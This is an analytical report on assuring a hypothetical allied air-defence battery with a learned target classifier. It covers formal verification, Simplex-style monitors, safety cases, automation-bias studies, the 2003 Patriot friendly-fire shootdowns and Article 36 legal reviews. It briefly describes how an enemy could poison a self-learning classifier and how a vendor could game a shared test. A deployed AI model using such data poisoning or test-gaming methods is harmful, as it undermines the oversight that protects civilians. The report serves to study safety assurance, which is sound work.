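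One way round this is to use a second network that generates images. The contest included networks that generate an image of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance and then estimate that distance from the image. The property to check is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a related method to turn a plain-language rule about right turns into limits that a verifier can check. But the proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, so it does not cover a home-built aircraft in sleet if the network never learned to generate one.

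*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the image network with estimates of how often the network gives each answer in each situation, then calculates the probability that the whole system reaches an unsafe state. This suits the battery better, because the allies want to know how often it will fire wrongly. The calculation still needs measured error rates, which can change with the weather or the country.

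The allies could instead prove the narrower rule that the battery never launches at an object that answers the radio identity check. That would protect an airliner with a working transponder, but not an ambulance helicopter whose transponder has failed or a farmer's drone that never had one.

### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Engineers can limit what the classifier can cause without proving anything about the classifier itself. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system while a simple monitor watches it. If the system comes close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since applied the idea to flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the architecture's purpose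 as constraining the "operational authority" of the learned part, since complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not possible.

A monitor is well suited to enforcing the rule against crossing the border, 12 kilometres away. Suppose a small program checks each interceptor's position ten times a second and triggers the self-destruct charge at 10 kilometres, and the charge takes half a second to work. With a tailwind of 15 metres a second, the interceptor flies at 95 metres a second, so it travels at most 57 metres past the limit. If it breaks up in level flight at 300 metres, the debris takes 7.8 seconds to fall and travels at most 743 metres further, ignoring the force of the blast. The debris therefore lands about 1.2 kilometres short of the border, whatever the classifier has done.

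By the same arithmetic, the allies' own envelope has a fault. If jamming leaves only the 120-second timer working, an interceptor in that tailwind flies 11.4 kilometres, and its debris could land about 140 metres inside the hostile state. With a 110-second timer, the debris would land about 800 metres short of the border.

| Rule for the battery | What the monitor has to measure | Can a monitor guarantee it? |
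|---|---|---|
| No interceptor crosses the border | Position and flight time | Yes, if the self-destruct charge works |
| No more than six launches without permission | A count | Yes |
| No launch after 10 seconds without contact with an officer | Time since the last signal | Yes |
| No launch at an object that answers the identity check | A radio reply | Yes, if the receiver works |
| No launch at anything wider than 5 metres | Apparent size and distance | Yes, within the error of the sensors |
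| No launch at a harmless drone | What its operator intends | No |
| No hostile drone gets through | Which objects are hostile | No, and a monitor that only blocks launches cannot make an interceptor hit |

The size rule is worth having. Nearly all crewed aircraft are much wider than the 3-metre drones in the envelope, so the rule would prevent most of the worst errors even when the classifier is wrong. But it cannot distinguish a farmer's drone from an attack drone of the same size. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. It proposes letting the monitor use the learned component's output, which designers normally forbid, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds.

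A Simplex design also needs a safe action to fall back on, and air defence may not have one. If a monitor blocks a doubtful launch, it could spare an airliner, but it could also let an attack drone reach a village. Sofia and colleagues point out that stopping is a suitable fallback for many civilian machines, whereas in defence inaction can be a failure. The allies could fall back on a gun that follows hand-written rules, or on the crew, but neither can guarantee correct identification.

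### What an explanation can add

If nobody can prove that the classifier is right, its engineers might at least explain its decisions. One method is to blank out parts of a picture and see whether the label changes. Shaya's radar experiments used the same idea to show that the network relied on the landscape. The explanation was correct, but it accounted for only a small part of the network's failure in new places.

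The British Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), acknowledges that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible, and it gives priority to measured performance and testing. This is reasonable for conditions that testers have covered. But in a new situation, the crew may have neither a relevant test result nor an explanation, and in a large raid they would have no time to read an explanation.

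The policy also describes an earlier problem, the loss of traceability. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "ignore anything above 300 metres" to the lines of code that carry it out. This is often impossible with a learned classifier, because training does not produce a line of code for each requirement. Governments at the Geneva talks also dispute the terms "traceable" and "explainable".

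Explanations are probably most useful to engineers after a failure. If blanking out a power line in the image removes a false alarm, they know to collect more recordings of power lines. Explanations help an officer at the screen less, because highlighting the drone's wing shows which pixels influenced the label, not whether the drone is hostile.

### Systems that keep learning

If the battery adjusted its classifier after every engagement, it might adapt to State B's geese by itself, but the allies' evidence about the old classifier would not cover the new one. If each battery learned separately, the allies could no longer pool their records to test one classifier quickly, and each classifier would change long before its battery had tracked enough traffic to show that the false alarm rate was low.

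An enemy could also influence the training. If it sent harmless drones along the same valley every evening for a month, the crew would keep dismissing the alarms, and the battery might learn to ignore that route. Attack drones could then use it. One advantage of separate learning is that the batteries would no longer share every fault.

The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed in service. It warns that adaptive systems would bring significant certification challenges, and suggests safety nets, manual overrides and "kill" switches for them. A workable compromise is to record data in the field, retrain the model centrally and release a new fixed version after testing. The border monitor would keep working even if the classifier changed daily, because it does not use the classifier's output.

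### Many drones acting together

The counting problem is worse for cooperating drones. If each of 20 drones can be searching, following, attacking, returning or waiting to regain a lost signal, the group has 5^20 possible states, about 95 trillion. A simulator checking a million states a second would need three years to cover them all, and longer if it also varied the weather or the enemy's behaviour.

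Some guarantees that hold for each drone also hold for the group. If a monitor keeps every drone on State B's side of the border, the whole group stays there. A limit on the total number of attacks is harder to guarantee. Suppose the drones are allowed six attacks in total and keep count by radio. If jamming splits them into two groups that cannot communicate, each group could make six attacks, for a total of twelve. The allies could prevent this by assigning one attack each to six particular drones before take-off, but the group would then lose an attack whenever the enemy shot down one of those drones before it attacked.

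Separate systems can also interact. One ally's battery might mistake the other's interceptors for attackers and fire at them, which could trigger more launches. The Ministry of Defence requires its teams to consider such knock-on failures as AI systems become more connected. Identical drones, like identical batteries, would share any software fault. According to *GURU*, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants points to the same danger, and the established safeguard is to mix designs. Mixing two designs would make a group harder to disable with one trick but also harder to analyse.

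### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single method covers the battery, so the allies need a way to combine trials, proofs and monitors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the usual form as a hierarchy, in which evidence supports small claims and those support larger ones. The battery's main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for civilians within its envelope, and it could rest on four others:

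- No interceptor or debris lands across the border. The evidence is the monitor's calculation, a proof of its code and repeated tests of the self-destruct charge.
- Wrongful shots stay below an agreed number a year. The evidence is months of ordinary traffic with the launcher disabled.
- Either duty officer can stop launches within 2 seconds. The evidence is timed drills, including drills under jamming.
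- The first three claims still hold after an update or a move. The evidence is a new set of trials each time.

Setting the argument out this way shows its weak points. The first claim assumes that the wind measurement is right, and the second rests on few recordings of rare aircraft. The main claim is also less certain than any of the four claims that support it. If the allies are 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, they can be only 81 per cent sure that all four are true.

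In a notice on AI, the Military Aviation Authority wants developers to include the risks of AI in the safety case, along with their uncertainty about the size of those risks. It also advises them to make safety depend less on the AI, for instance by adding monitors built with traditional techniques. Where no suitable standard for AI exists, developers may use trials and analysis to argue that a system is safe, but they must keep watching for counter-evidence in service. The notice concerns flight safety, so it would help with an interceptor that strays but offers little guidance on choosing the right target.

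The Ministry of Defence's policy is broader. It requires performance targets with a level of confidence that matches the risk, and limits on what the AI can do, such as where or when it can operate. Weapons receive special attention, and projects with a "critical" ethical risk go to one of the department's most senior officials or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry described the policy in 2024 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

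The people who want approval usually write the safety case, so they may collect the evidence that supports their claims and overlook the rest. State B should therefore appoint its own reviewers, who try to disprove each claim and can order new trials.

### Convincing another government

State A can show State B much about the border rule. The monitor is a short program that contains nothing about the classifier, so State A can hand it over, and State B's engineers can prove its properties themselves. They must then confirm that the battery runs that program and that nobody replaces it later.

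Identification is much harder to verify, and secrecy is only part of the reason. State A may well withhold its source code. But even if it shared the code, the training data and every test record, nobody could state the property "never engages a harmless object" in a form that a verifier could check. State B would have statistics from past conditions and could repeat the trials, but it could not prove how the system would behave next winter. The British policy accepts less than proof between partners. Before using foreign AI, a responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance. For British AI that goes abroad, the officer should be satisfied "as far as possible" about its use.

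A neighbour outside the alliance has less evidence of how the system will behave. The allies could invite its officers to watch an interceptor fly towards the border and destroy itself at 10 kilometres. This would show that the rule worked on that day with that software, but the allies could install different software within hours.

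## Checking whether human operators would catch an error

Nobody can prove that the battery identifies its targets correctly, so its safety case depends heavily on the operator at the screen. Timed drills can show that an operator can stop launches within 2 seconds, but not that the operator would notice a mistake and decide to stop them.

### How long an operator has

The operator cannot use all of the 100 seconds that a drone takes to cover the last 5 kilometres, because the interceptor needs time to reach it. If the allies want to stop every drone at least 1 kilometre out, they must intercept each one within 80 seconds. An interceptor flying at 80 metres a second takes 12.5 seconds to travel that kilometre, so the operator must decide within 67.5 seconds. If twenty drones arrive side by side, the operator has about 3.4 seconds for each, compared with 5 seconds if the full 100 were available.

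Suppose a real check, in which the operator studies the camera picture and compares the track with flight plans, takes 15 seconds. An operator who approves each shot can check four drones before the time runs out. If a fifth arrives, the operator must let it through or approve a shot without checking. Approval is then no longer a safeguard, although the log will still record that a person approved every launch.

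When the battery fires by itself, the operator can still destroy an interceptor in flight. Drone and interceptor approach each other at 130 metres a second, so if the drone is 5 kilometres away at launch, they meet 38 seconds later. That is plenty of time to check one target, but if the battery launches all six interceptors at once, the operator can check only two of the targets. A light aircraft that strays into a raid therefore gets much less protection from the crew than one that passes when there is no raid.

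### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army battery in Kuwait fired a Patriot missile at a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. Patriot is the Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a British board of inquiry found.

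Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and their failure to answer an identity check. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in the world, and a jet descending towards the airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat known from Iraq.

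The identity check should have saved the aircraft. A ground station sends a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The battery's equipment for encrypted checks worked, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without any warning to the crew. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide picture of the airspace.

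The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification query, got no answer and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board concluded that they had about a minute to decide. The Army psychologist Hawley (2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, though the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

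A person did check before this shot, but relied on the same missing reply that had contributed to the software's error. The crew had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little outside information that might have made them doubt it.

### The American F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. They had detected a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. According to Hawley, the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be the target to launch status, and two interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the findings published by US Central Command, which ran the war, did not explain the misidentification.

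The two matching reports may have looked like confirmation to the staff in the command centre, but both came from Patriots, and a fault in the classification software could have produced them both. An independent check would have had to come from a different kind of sensor or from someone who knew where White was.

### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to a failure in the aircraft's transponder, and its investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command disciplined nobody for either loss. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports a spokeswoman's statement that no action was warranted in the F/A-18 case.

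The British board accepted that the transponder had failed, but it also listed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training as contributory factors. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the encrypted identity system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. It asked for more operator control.

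Training left Patriot crews poor judges of the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Hawley found an earlier cause, which was that operators were never taught about the misclassification of objects that operational tests had revealed.

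Ding (2024) puts more weight on procurement, arguing that decisions by senior officials and contractors about software development were central to the accident risk. If Ding is right, much of the danger would remain even if the crews were retrained. The British findings partly support this, since tighter criteria might have kept the Tornado off the crew's list of threats.

### Why another state's settings killed an allied crew

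The Tornado flew the published speed and height for its return to base, but the planners who wrote that procedure had not properly allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. A US-led air operations centre controlled the airspace, while the land commander held operational command of the American batteries. The British crew's safety therefore depended on the US Army's classification criteria, firing rules and training. On the British side, the aircraft's transponder was faulty and, according to Britain's own board, the instructions about flying without one were misleading.

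States A and B could easily repeat this. State B's pilots need to know which flight profiles the battery treats as hostile, but State A has good reason to keep the list secret, because an enemy could use it to get past the battery. State B can still learn a good deal without it. With the launcher disabled, its pilots could fly their usual approaches past the battery, first with transponders on and then off, and record which aircraft it flags. They would have to repeat the flights after every change to the software or the approach routes.

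### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest test of it in a military setting, covered about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person looked at pictures of partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The advice came at random from an AI or a human analyst and could be right or wrong. It carried a note on whether its source had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing it.

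People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. They may be right, but some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants had also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so deferring was often sensible.

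It is unclear how much the countries differed, because Horowitz and Kahn adjusted their results for country but did not report a separate rate for each. Their main statistical model, which included country, age, education and the type of advice, explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in whether people changed their answers. Nationality therefore had little effect on most individual choices, though the rates could still differ between countries by several percentage points.

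Soldiers may behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those rounds include ones where the advice was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

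The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably much too high. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, about 1,560 easier rounds should have included AI advice, and the study counts 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start, received matching advice and kept their answer would count as rejecting it.

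The result on wrong advice is better founded, but it does not prove that military training protects people against such advice. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the others. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not separate the effects of training from those of selection. The cadets were not under fire during the test. They were all American, while the comparison group came from nine countries, so the study cannot show how one ally's soldiers would compare with another's.

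### How to test a crew

The allies can test a crew much as they tested the battery. They feed recorded tracks to the screen with the launcher disabled, include some that the battery has misclassified, and count how many of those errors the crew stops. If the crew catches 29 errors in a row, the formula for clean trials gives 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 90 per cent of such errors. The test must also include hostile drones, because otherwise a crew that blocked every shot would get a perfect score.

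Ordinary service gives crews too little practice at catching errors. In peacetime the battery flags about 20 objects a year, so each of five crews would see about four, two of them harmless. Drills with recordings could provide more practice, but a crew that expects recordings may dismiss a real attack as another exercise. The allies could reduce this risk by running drills only while a second crew stands ready to fire.

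### Training on failures

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is part of the case for showing crews the machine's mistakes. As the classifier improves, its crew gets less practice at doubting it. Planting errors in drills would give the crew some of that practice, though the planted errors may not resemble the next real fault.

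The Army's experience is less encouraging. Before a 2006 test of improved Patriot software, Hawley watched a unit complete its training events without meeting its performance goals. Friendly-fire engagements, and conditions likely to cause them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Hawley wanted less repetition of set drills and more practice judging unfamiliar situations. The test doesn't show whether that would work, because the unit never properly received that training.

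### Showing the operator uncertainty

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when testing was unfinished. Comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. This suggests that information about reliability helps people who have learned how to use it. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants read a sentence about past testing and did not see a live estimate of uncertainty.

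Showing operators only a confidence score could do harm. An operator who saw the Air Force targeting program's misplaced 90 per cent confidence would have trusted the program more. Showing which checks the system has made would be better. A Patriot display that read "no reply to encrypted code, second code not loaded, no link to headquarters" would have given the crew reasons to hesitate that a missile symbol did not give them.

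### Limiting simultaneous engagements

None of these studies tests a limit on the number of interceptors in the air, but the invented battery's figures show what such a limit could achieve. The example assumes twenty drones flying side by side, six interceptors that always hit, and 15 seconds for each check.

| How the crew runs the battery | Drones engaged | Engagements checked in time | Distance of the last interception |
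|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each shot | 4 | 4 | 1.2 km |
| Battery launches all six at once | 6 | 2 | 3.1 km |
| Battery keeps only two in the air at a time | 6 | 4, perhaps 5 | 1.2 km |

If the battery has at most two interceptors in the air at a time, the operator can check later targets before firing at them. The battery still uses all six interceptors, and the crew checks at least twice as many shots. But the last drones get much closer, leaving hardly any time for a second attempt if an interceptor misses. With this limit, the battery would miss some faster drones it could otherwise intercept, so the allies should recalculate the limit for each new threat.

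### When to switch to manual

Switching to a mode in which a person must confirm engagements does not guarantee a better decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that in some of the 2003 incidents, the person who had to confirm the engagement confirmed a wrong identification. Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, has since written that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

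A sudden handover to human control can also go wrong. In 2009 ice on an Air France airliner disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The pilots, who rarely flew by hand in such conditions, stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic. A battery that passed control to its crew in the middle of a raid could put them in a similar position.

The allies should therefore tie the switch to conditions they can recognise early. Every shot should need approval after a ceasefire, when identity codes are missing, or when the link to air traffic control fails. The link would need a backup in case of jamming, such as the buried cable.

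### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to human approval is that it can make the defence too slow to work. If each check takes 15 seconds, the operator stops four drones out of twenty, however many interceptors the battery holds. Patriot's record also supports the objection. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Slower crews might have let some through.

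Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots were against friendly aircraft. The value of a delay depends on what the crew can learn during it and how likely the target is to be harmless. At the invented battery, about half of peacetime alarms are wrong and drones usually come singly, so a 15-second delay makes firing much safer and weakens the defence only a little. In a raid during open war, nearly every alarm is right, and checking each one would mainly help the attacker. The allies could require human approval when there are up to four simultaneous targets and allow supervised automatic firing when there are more. An enemy might then send five cheap drones to force the battery into automatic fire, so an officer should also have to confirm that a raid is under way.

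### The same battery under two crews

The US Army and Navy supervise similar weapons differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can identify and engage targets automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several sailors work on identifying each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warned them that identification equipment may be faulty. The Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988 an Aegis crew misread correct data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

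Crews from States A and B could differ at least as much. Suppose each state runs the invented battery for a peacetime year and gets 10 wrong alarms and 9.5 right ones. State A's soldiers, who have learned to trust the system, stop 20 per cent of the wrong shots and 2 per cent of the right ones. State B's soldiers, who have learned to doubt it, stop 80 per cent of the wrong shots and 20 per cent of the right ones. State A's crews would fire at eight harmless objects a year and block a justified shot about once in five years. State B's would fire at two harmless objects a year and let through about two hostile drones that the battery had correctly identified. As with weather, the allies should publish a separate result for each crew.

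Rules of engagement can widen the gap. In 2003 Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but their self-defence rules let crews fire at what looked like a missile aimed at them. A shared operating envelope would have the same weakness if State A's soldiers could set it aside whenever they believed they were under attack. State B should insist that the envelope specify whether national self-defence rules override it, and what evidence of an attack a crew needs before relying on them.

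## Reviewing, buying and sharing systems between states

Before State B's officers may use the battery, somebody in State B has to decide whether it is lawful. State B can gather some evidence for that decision by drilling its own crews, but State A, the seller, holds most of the rest.

### A legal review by the state that did not build the battery

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so State B must carry out a review even though it did not build the system. It cannot simply copy State A's review, because the two states may have joined different treaties and State A's reviewers considered State A's air traffic and crews.

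No outside body will check State B's answer. When governments negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to judge new weapons. The proposal won too little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, and Article 36 left the reviews to national governments. The ICRC reads the article as implying that parties must set up internal review procedures and that other parties can ask about them.

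| What State B's reviewers must decide | Evidence that would help | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban the weapon outright? | Warhead design, for example whether X-rays can detect its fragments in a body | State A |
| Would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Tests of the warhead's effects | State A |
| Can a crew direct it at military targets? | Catch rates and false alarm rates in each condition, with the number of trials | State A, until State B runs local trials |
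| Can a commander limit its effects? | Tests of the self-destruct charge and the cap on launches | Both |
| Can a commander foresee the harm to civilians? | Debris maps, crew drills and a list of known failures | Both |

The reviewers should be able to settle the questions about banned weapons and suffering fairly quickly from the warhead's design. It is much harder to decide whether a crew can direct the battery at military targets. No treaty gives a maximum error rate, and a lawyer cannot derive one from the word "indiscriminate". But the reviewers can give different answers for different circumstances. For example, they could approve supervised automatic firing for wartime raids and require an officer's approval for every shot in peacetime, when about half of the battery's alarms are wrong.

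Human rights law and the rules protecting civil aircraft, rather than the law of armed conflict, govern shots fired in peacetime. Article 36 reviews cover these rules where they bind the reviewing state, as they do any other rule of international law. Reviewers who considered only wartime would leave out peacetime, when half the alarms are wrong.

### Which changes should reopen the review

A review covers the version the reviewers examined. The December 2025 draft of the Geneva text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The British delegation preferred the word "material", because lawyers who review weapons already know that standard. It also said, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, that reviewers should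 ask whether the modified weapon can still be used lawfully. The draft seemed to ask whether the modification itself was lawful, which is a less useful question.

Neither adjective is enough to decide practical cases. Suppose State A lowers the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. Only one number changes, but the battery might now flag 30 harmless objects a year instead of 10, so State B should reopen the review. Redrawing the operator's map could change thousands of lines of code but require only a new crew drill.

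Two versions of a system can also produce the same number of false alarms but differ in what they wrongly flag. If the old version flagged ten geese and the new one flags ten light aircraft, the new one is much more dangerous to people. When the allies replay their old recordings through a new version, they should therefore list every object whose label changed.

Small changes also add up. Suppose the contract reopens the review when an update raises wrongful flags by 10 per cent, and each monthly update raises them by 5 per cent. No single update would reopen the review, yet after a year the battery would wrongly flag about 18 objects instead of 10. State B should compare each new version with the one its lawyers last approved, rather than with the previous month's.

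Brazil reminded the Geneva experts of earlier American wording about substantial changes in the circumstances in which a system can lawfully be used. Under such wording, moving the battery to new terrain could also reopen the review.

State A will object that reviews delay urgent fixes, and sometimes it will be right. If the enemy has found a way to blind the battery, State B needs the repair that night. State B could install the new version at once and require an officer to approve every shot for 30 days while the reviewers examine it.

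### How many states review weapons

Researchers in the 2010s generally counted fewer than twenty states with a formal review procedure, out of more than 170 parties to the protocol. The actual number may be higher, because a government can review weapons without announcing it. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, published a collection of national procedures to encourage more governments to comply. Having a formal procedure doesn't guarantee that the reviewers understand machine learning.

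Ukraine told the Geneva experts on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews while some parties to it have none, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States, which has never ratified the protocol, set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Ukraine called weapon reviews an emerging standard of international law and wanted the text to cover modifications separately from new weapons, as a safeguard against misuse.

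Türkiye, which is also outside the protocol, was much more guarded. It objected to wording taken from Article 36 and asked for the qualifier "as appropriate". When it joined the consensus on 4 September, it stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that Türkiye's acceptance did not make the text customary law. An earlier SIPRI paper notes the opposite argument, that the duty to review binds every state, including those outside the protocol. If State A took Türkiye's view, State B could not assume that anyone had reviewed the battery as Article 36 requires.

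The clause on modifications met more opposition. The American delegation said on 3 September that it could not accept the clause, and the Russian delegation called it redundant. State B would do better to put its own rule on modifications in the contract than to rely on the Geneva text.

Even a government willing to review its weapons may struggle to keep up when many separate groups develop and modify them. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting in Kyiv where the Red Cross brought together lawyers, soldiers and engineers to discuss how to review such weapons. Suppose 200 front-line workshops each change their drones' software once a week. They would produce 10,400 versions a year, and a lawyer who reviewed one every working day would get through about 250. The ministry would have to approve some kinds of change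 in advance, such as new radio frequencies, and send any change that affects target selection to the lawyers.

### What a partner needs to know

State B's reviewers and crews need five kinds of information from State A:

- **Test results for each condition**, with the number of trials. A single average could hide the battery's poor catch rate in snow.
- **Known failures**, including those that State A thinks it has fixed. Patriot's operators in 2003 lacked this information.
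- **A description of the training data.** If State B learned that 40 of the 50,000 recordings show light aircraft and none shows snow, it would know where to begin its own tests.
- **Logs** from every battery in service, including alarms that the crews dismissed.
- **The update history**, with the date of each version, the reason for it and the results of its tests.

State A has some good reasons to withhold a list of known failures, since an enemy could also use it to get a drone past the battery. The risk of a leak grows with each customer that holds the list. If ten states hold it and each has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 26 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent within five years.

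Commercial secrecy is another reason to withhold information. A patent protects an invention but also makes it public, so a company may prefer to keep its methods secret. It also has an interest in keeping expensive recordings from competitors. Some of the software may belong to suppliers whose licences forbid disclosure. State A may also fear that an honest list of failures would reduce its sales, which is the reason State B has least cause to respect.

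The Geneva experts left these conflicts to the states concerned. Their December 2025 draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial restrictions. The British delegation thought this was the most valuable part of the clause because it could build confidence in other states' standards. But a state can explain how it reviews weapons without revealing anything about a particular battery.

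Türkiye said on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, that the final report does not oblige states to share source code or training data. State B could still ask for them in a contract. It may not need them, because source code would prove little about how well the battery identifies targets, and a good description of the training data would show most of the gaps.

Other deleted wording matters more to a buyer. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to keep requirements for testing in realistic and variable conditions and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting. The final text of the talks dropped the words on predictability and reliability, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that explainability and traceability were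 dropped too. During the talks, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had suggested a more concrete sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, so that they could reconstruct how a system had behaved. A buyer can put that sentence into a contract almost unchanged.

### Testing without exchanging secrets

The allies can avoid part of the dispute with a sealed test. State B brings 3,000 of its own recordings to a locked room, State A's software labels them, and State B's staff count the errors. State A's engineers do not keep the recordings, and State B's staff do not open the software. State B learns how well the battery's software identifies local geese and light aircraft, and State A reveals only the results.

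State B can use each recording only a few times. If State A's engineers learned which recordings the software got wrong, they could train the next version on them, raising its test score without necessarily improving it elsewhere. State B should therefore report errors only as totals for each condition and add new recordings every season. A sealed test also covers only what State B has recorded, so it complements State A's list of known failures but cannot replace it.

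### What NATO has agreed

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the use of military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. In February 2023 NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard to turn the principles into checks, aiming to finish by the end of that year. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO called for testing and evaluation arrangements across the alliance.

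NATO's members have thus agreed on the qualities a system should have. Their published strategies set no maximum false alarm rate or minimum number of trials, and do not oblige one member to accept another's certificate. If States A and B were members, both could endorse "reliability" and still disagree about whether 100 test drones were enough.

Two NATO members, the United States and Türkiye, were more cautious in Geneva. The United States opposed similar wording, and Türkiye asked for a qualifier because absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Both were probably more willing to accept such wording as alliance policy than in a text that could become the basis of a treaty.

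### What AUKUS has tested

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run joint trials. In April 2023 the three countries operated AI-equipped drones together at Upavon in England. The drones detected and tracked military vehicles, and the partners exchanged AI models and retrained them during flights. Later that year a trial in Australia exposed robotic vehicles to electronic attack.

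These trials showed that one country's model could run on another's equipment. The public announcements gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy the models lost on the new equipment. Staged trials with known vehicles also provide little evidence about whether a system would avoid targeting an ambulance.

When states exchange models, their existing legal reviews may not cover the resulting systems. For example, State A and State B may each have reviewed their own model on their own drone, but neither has reviewed State A's model on State B's drone. Swapping models could take only minutes, so the partners would have to test and review likely combinations in advance.

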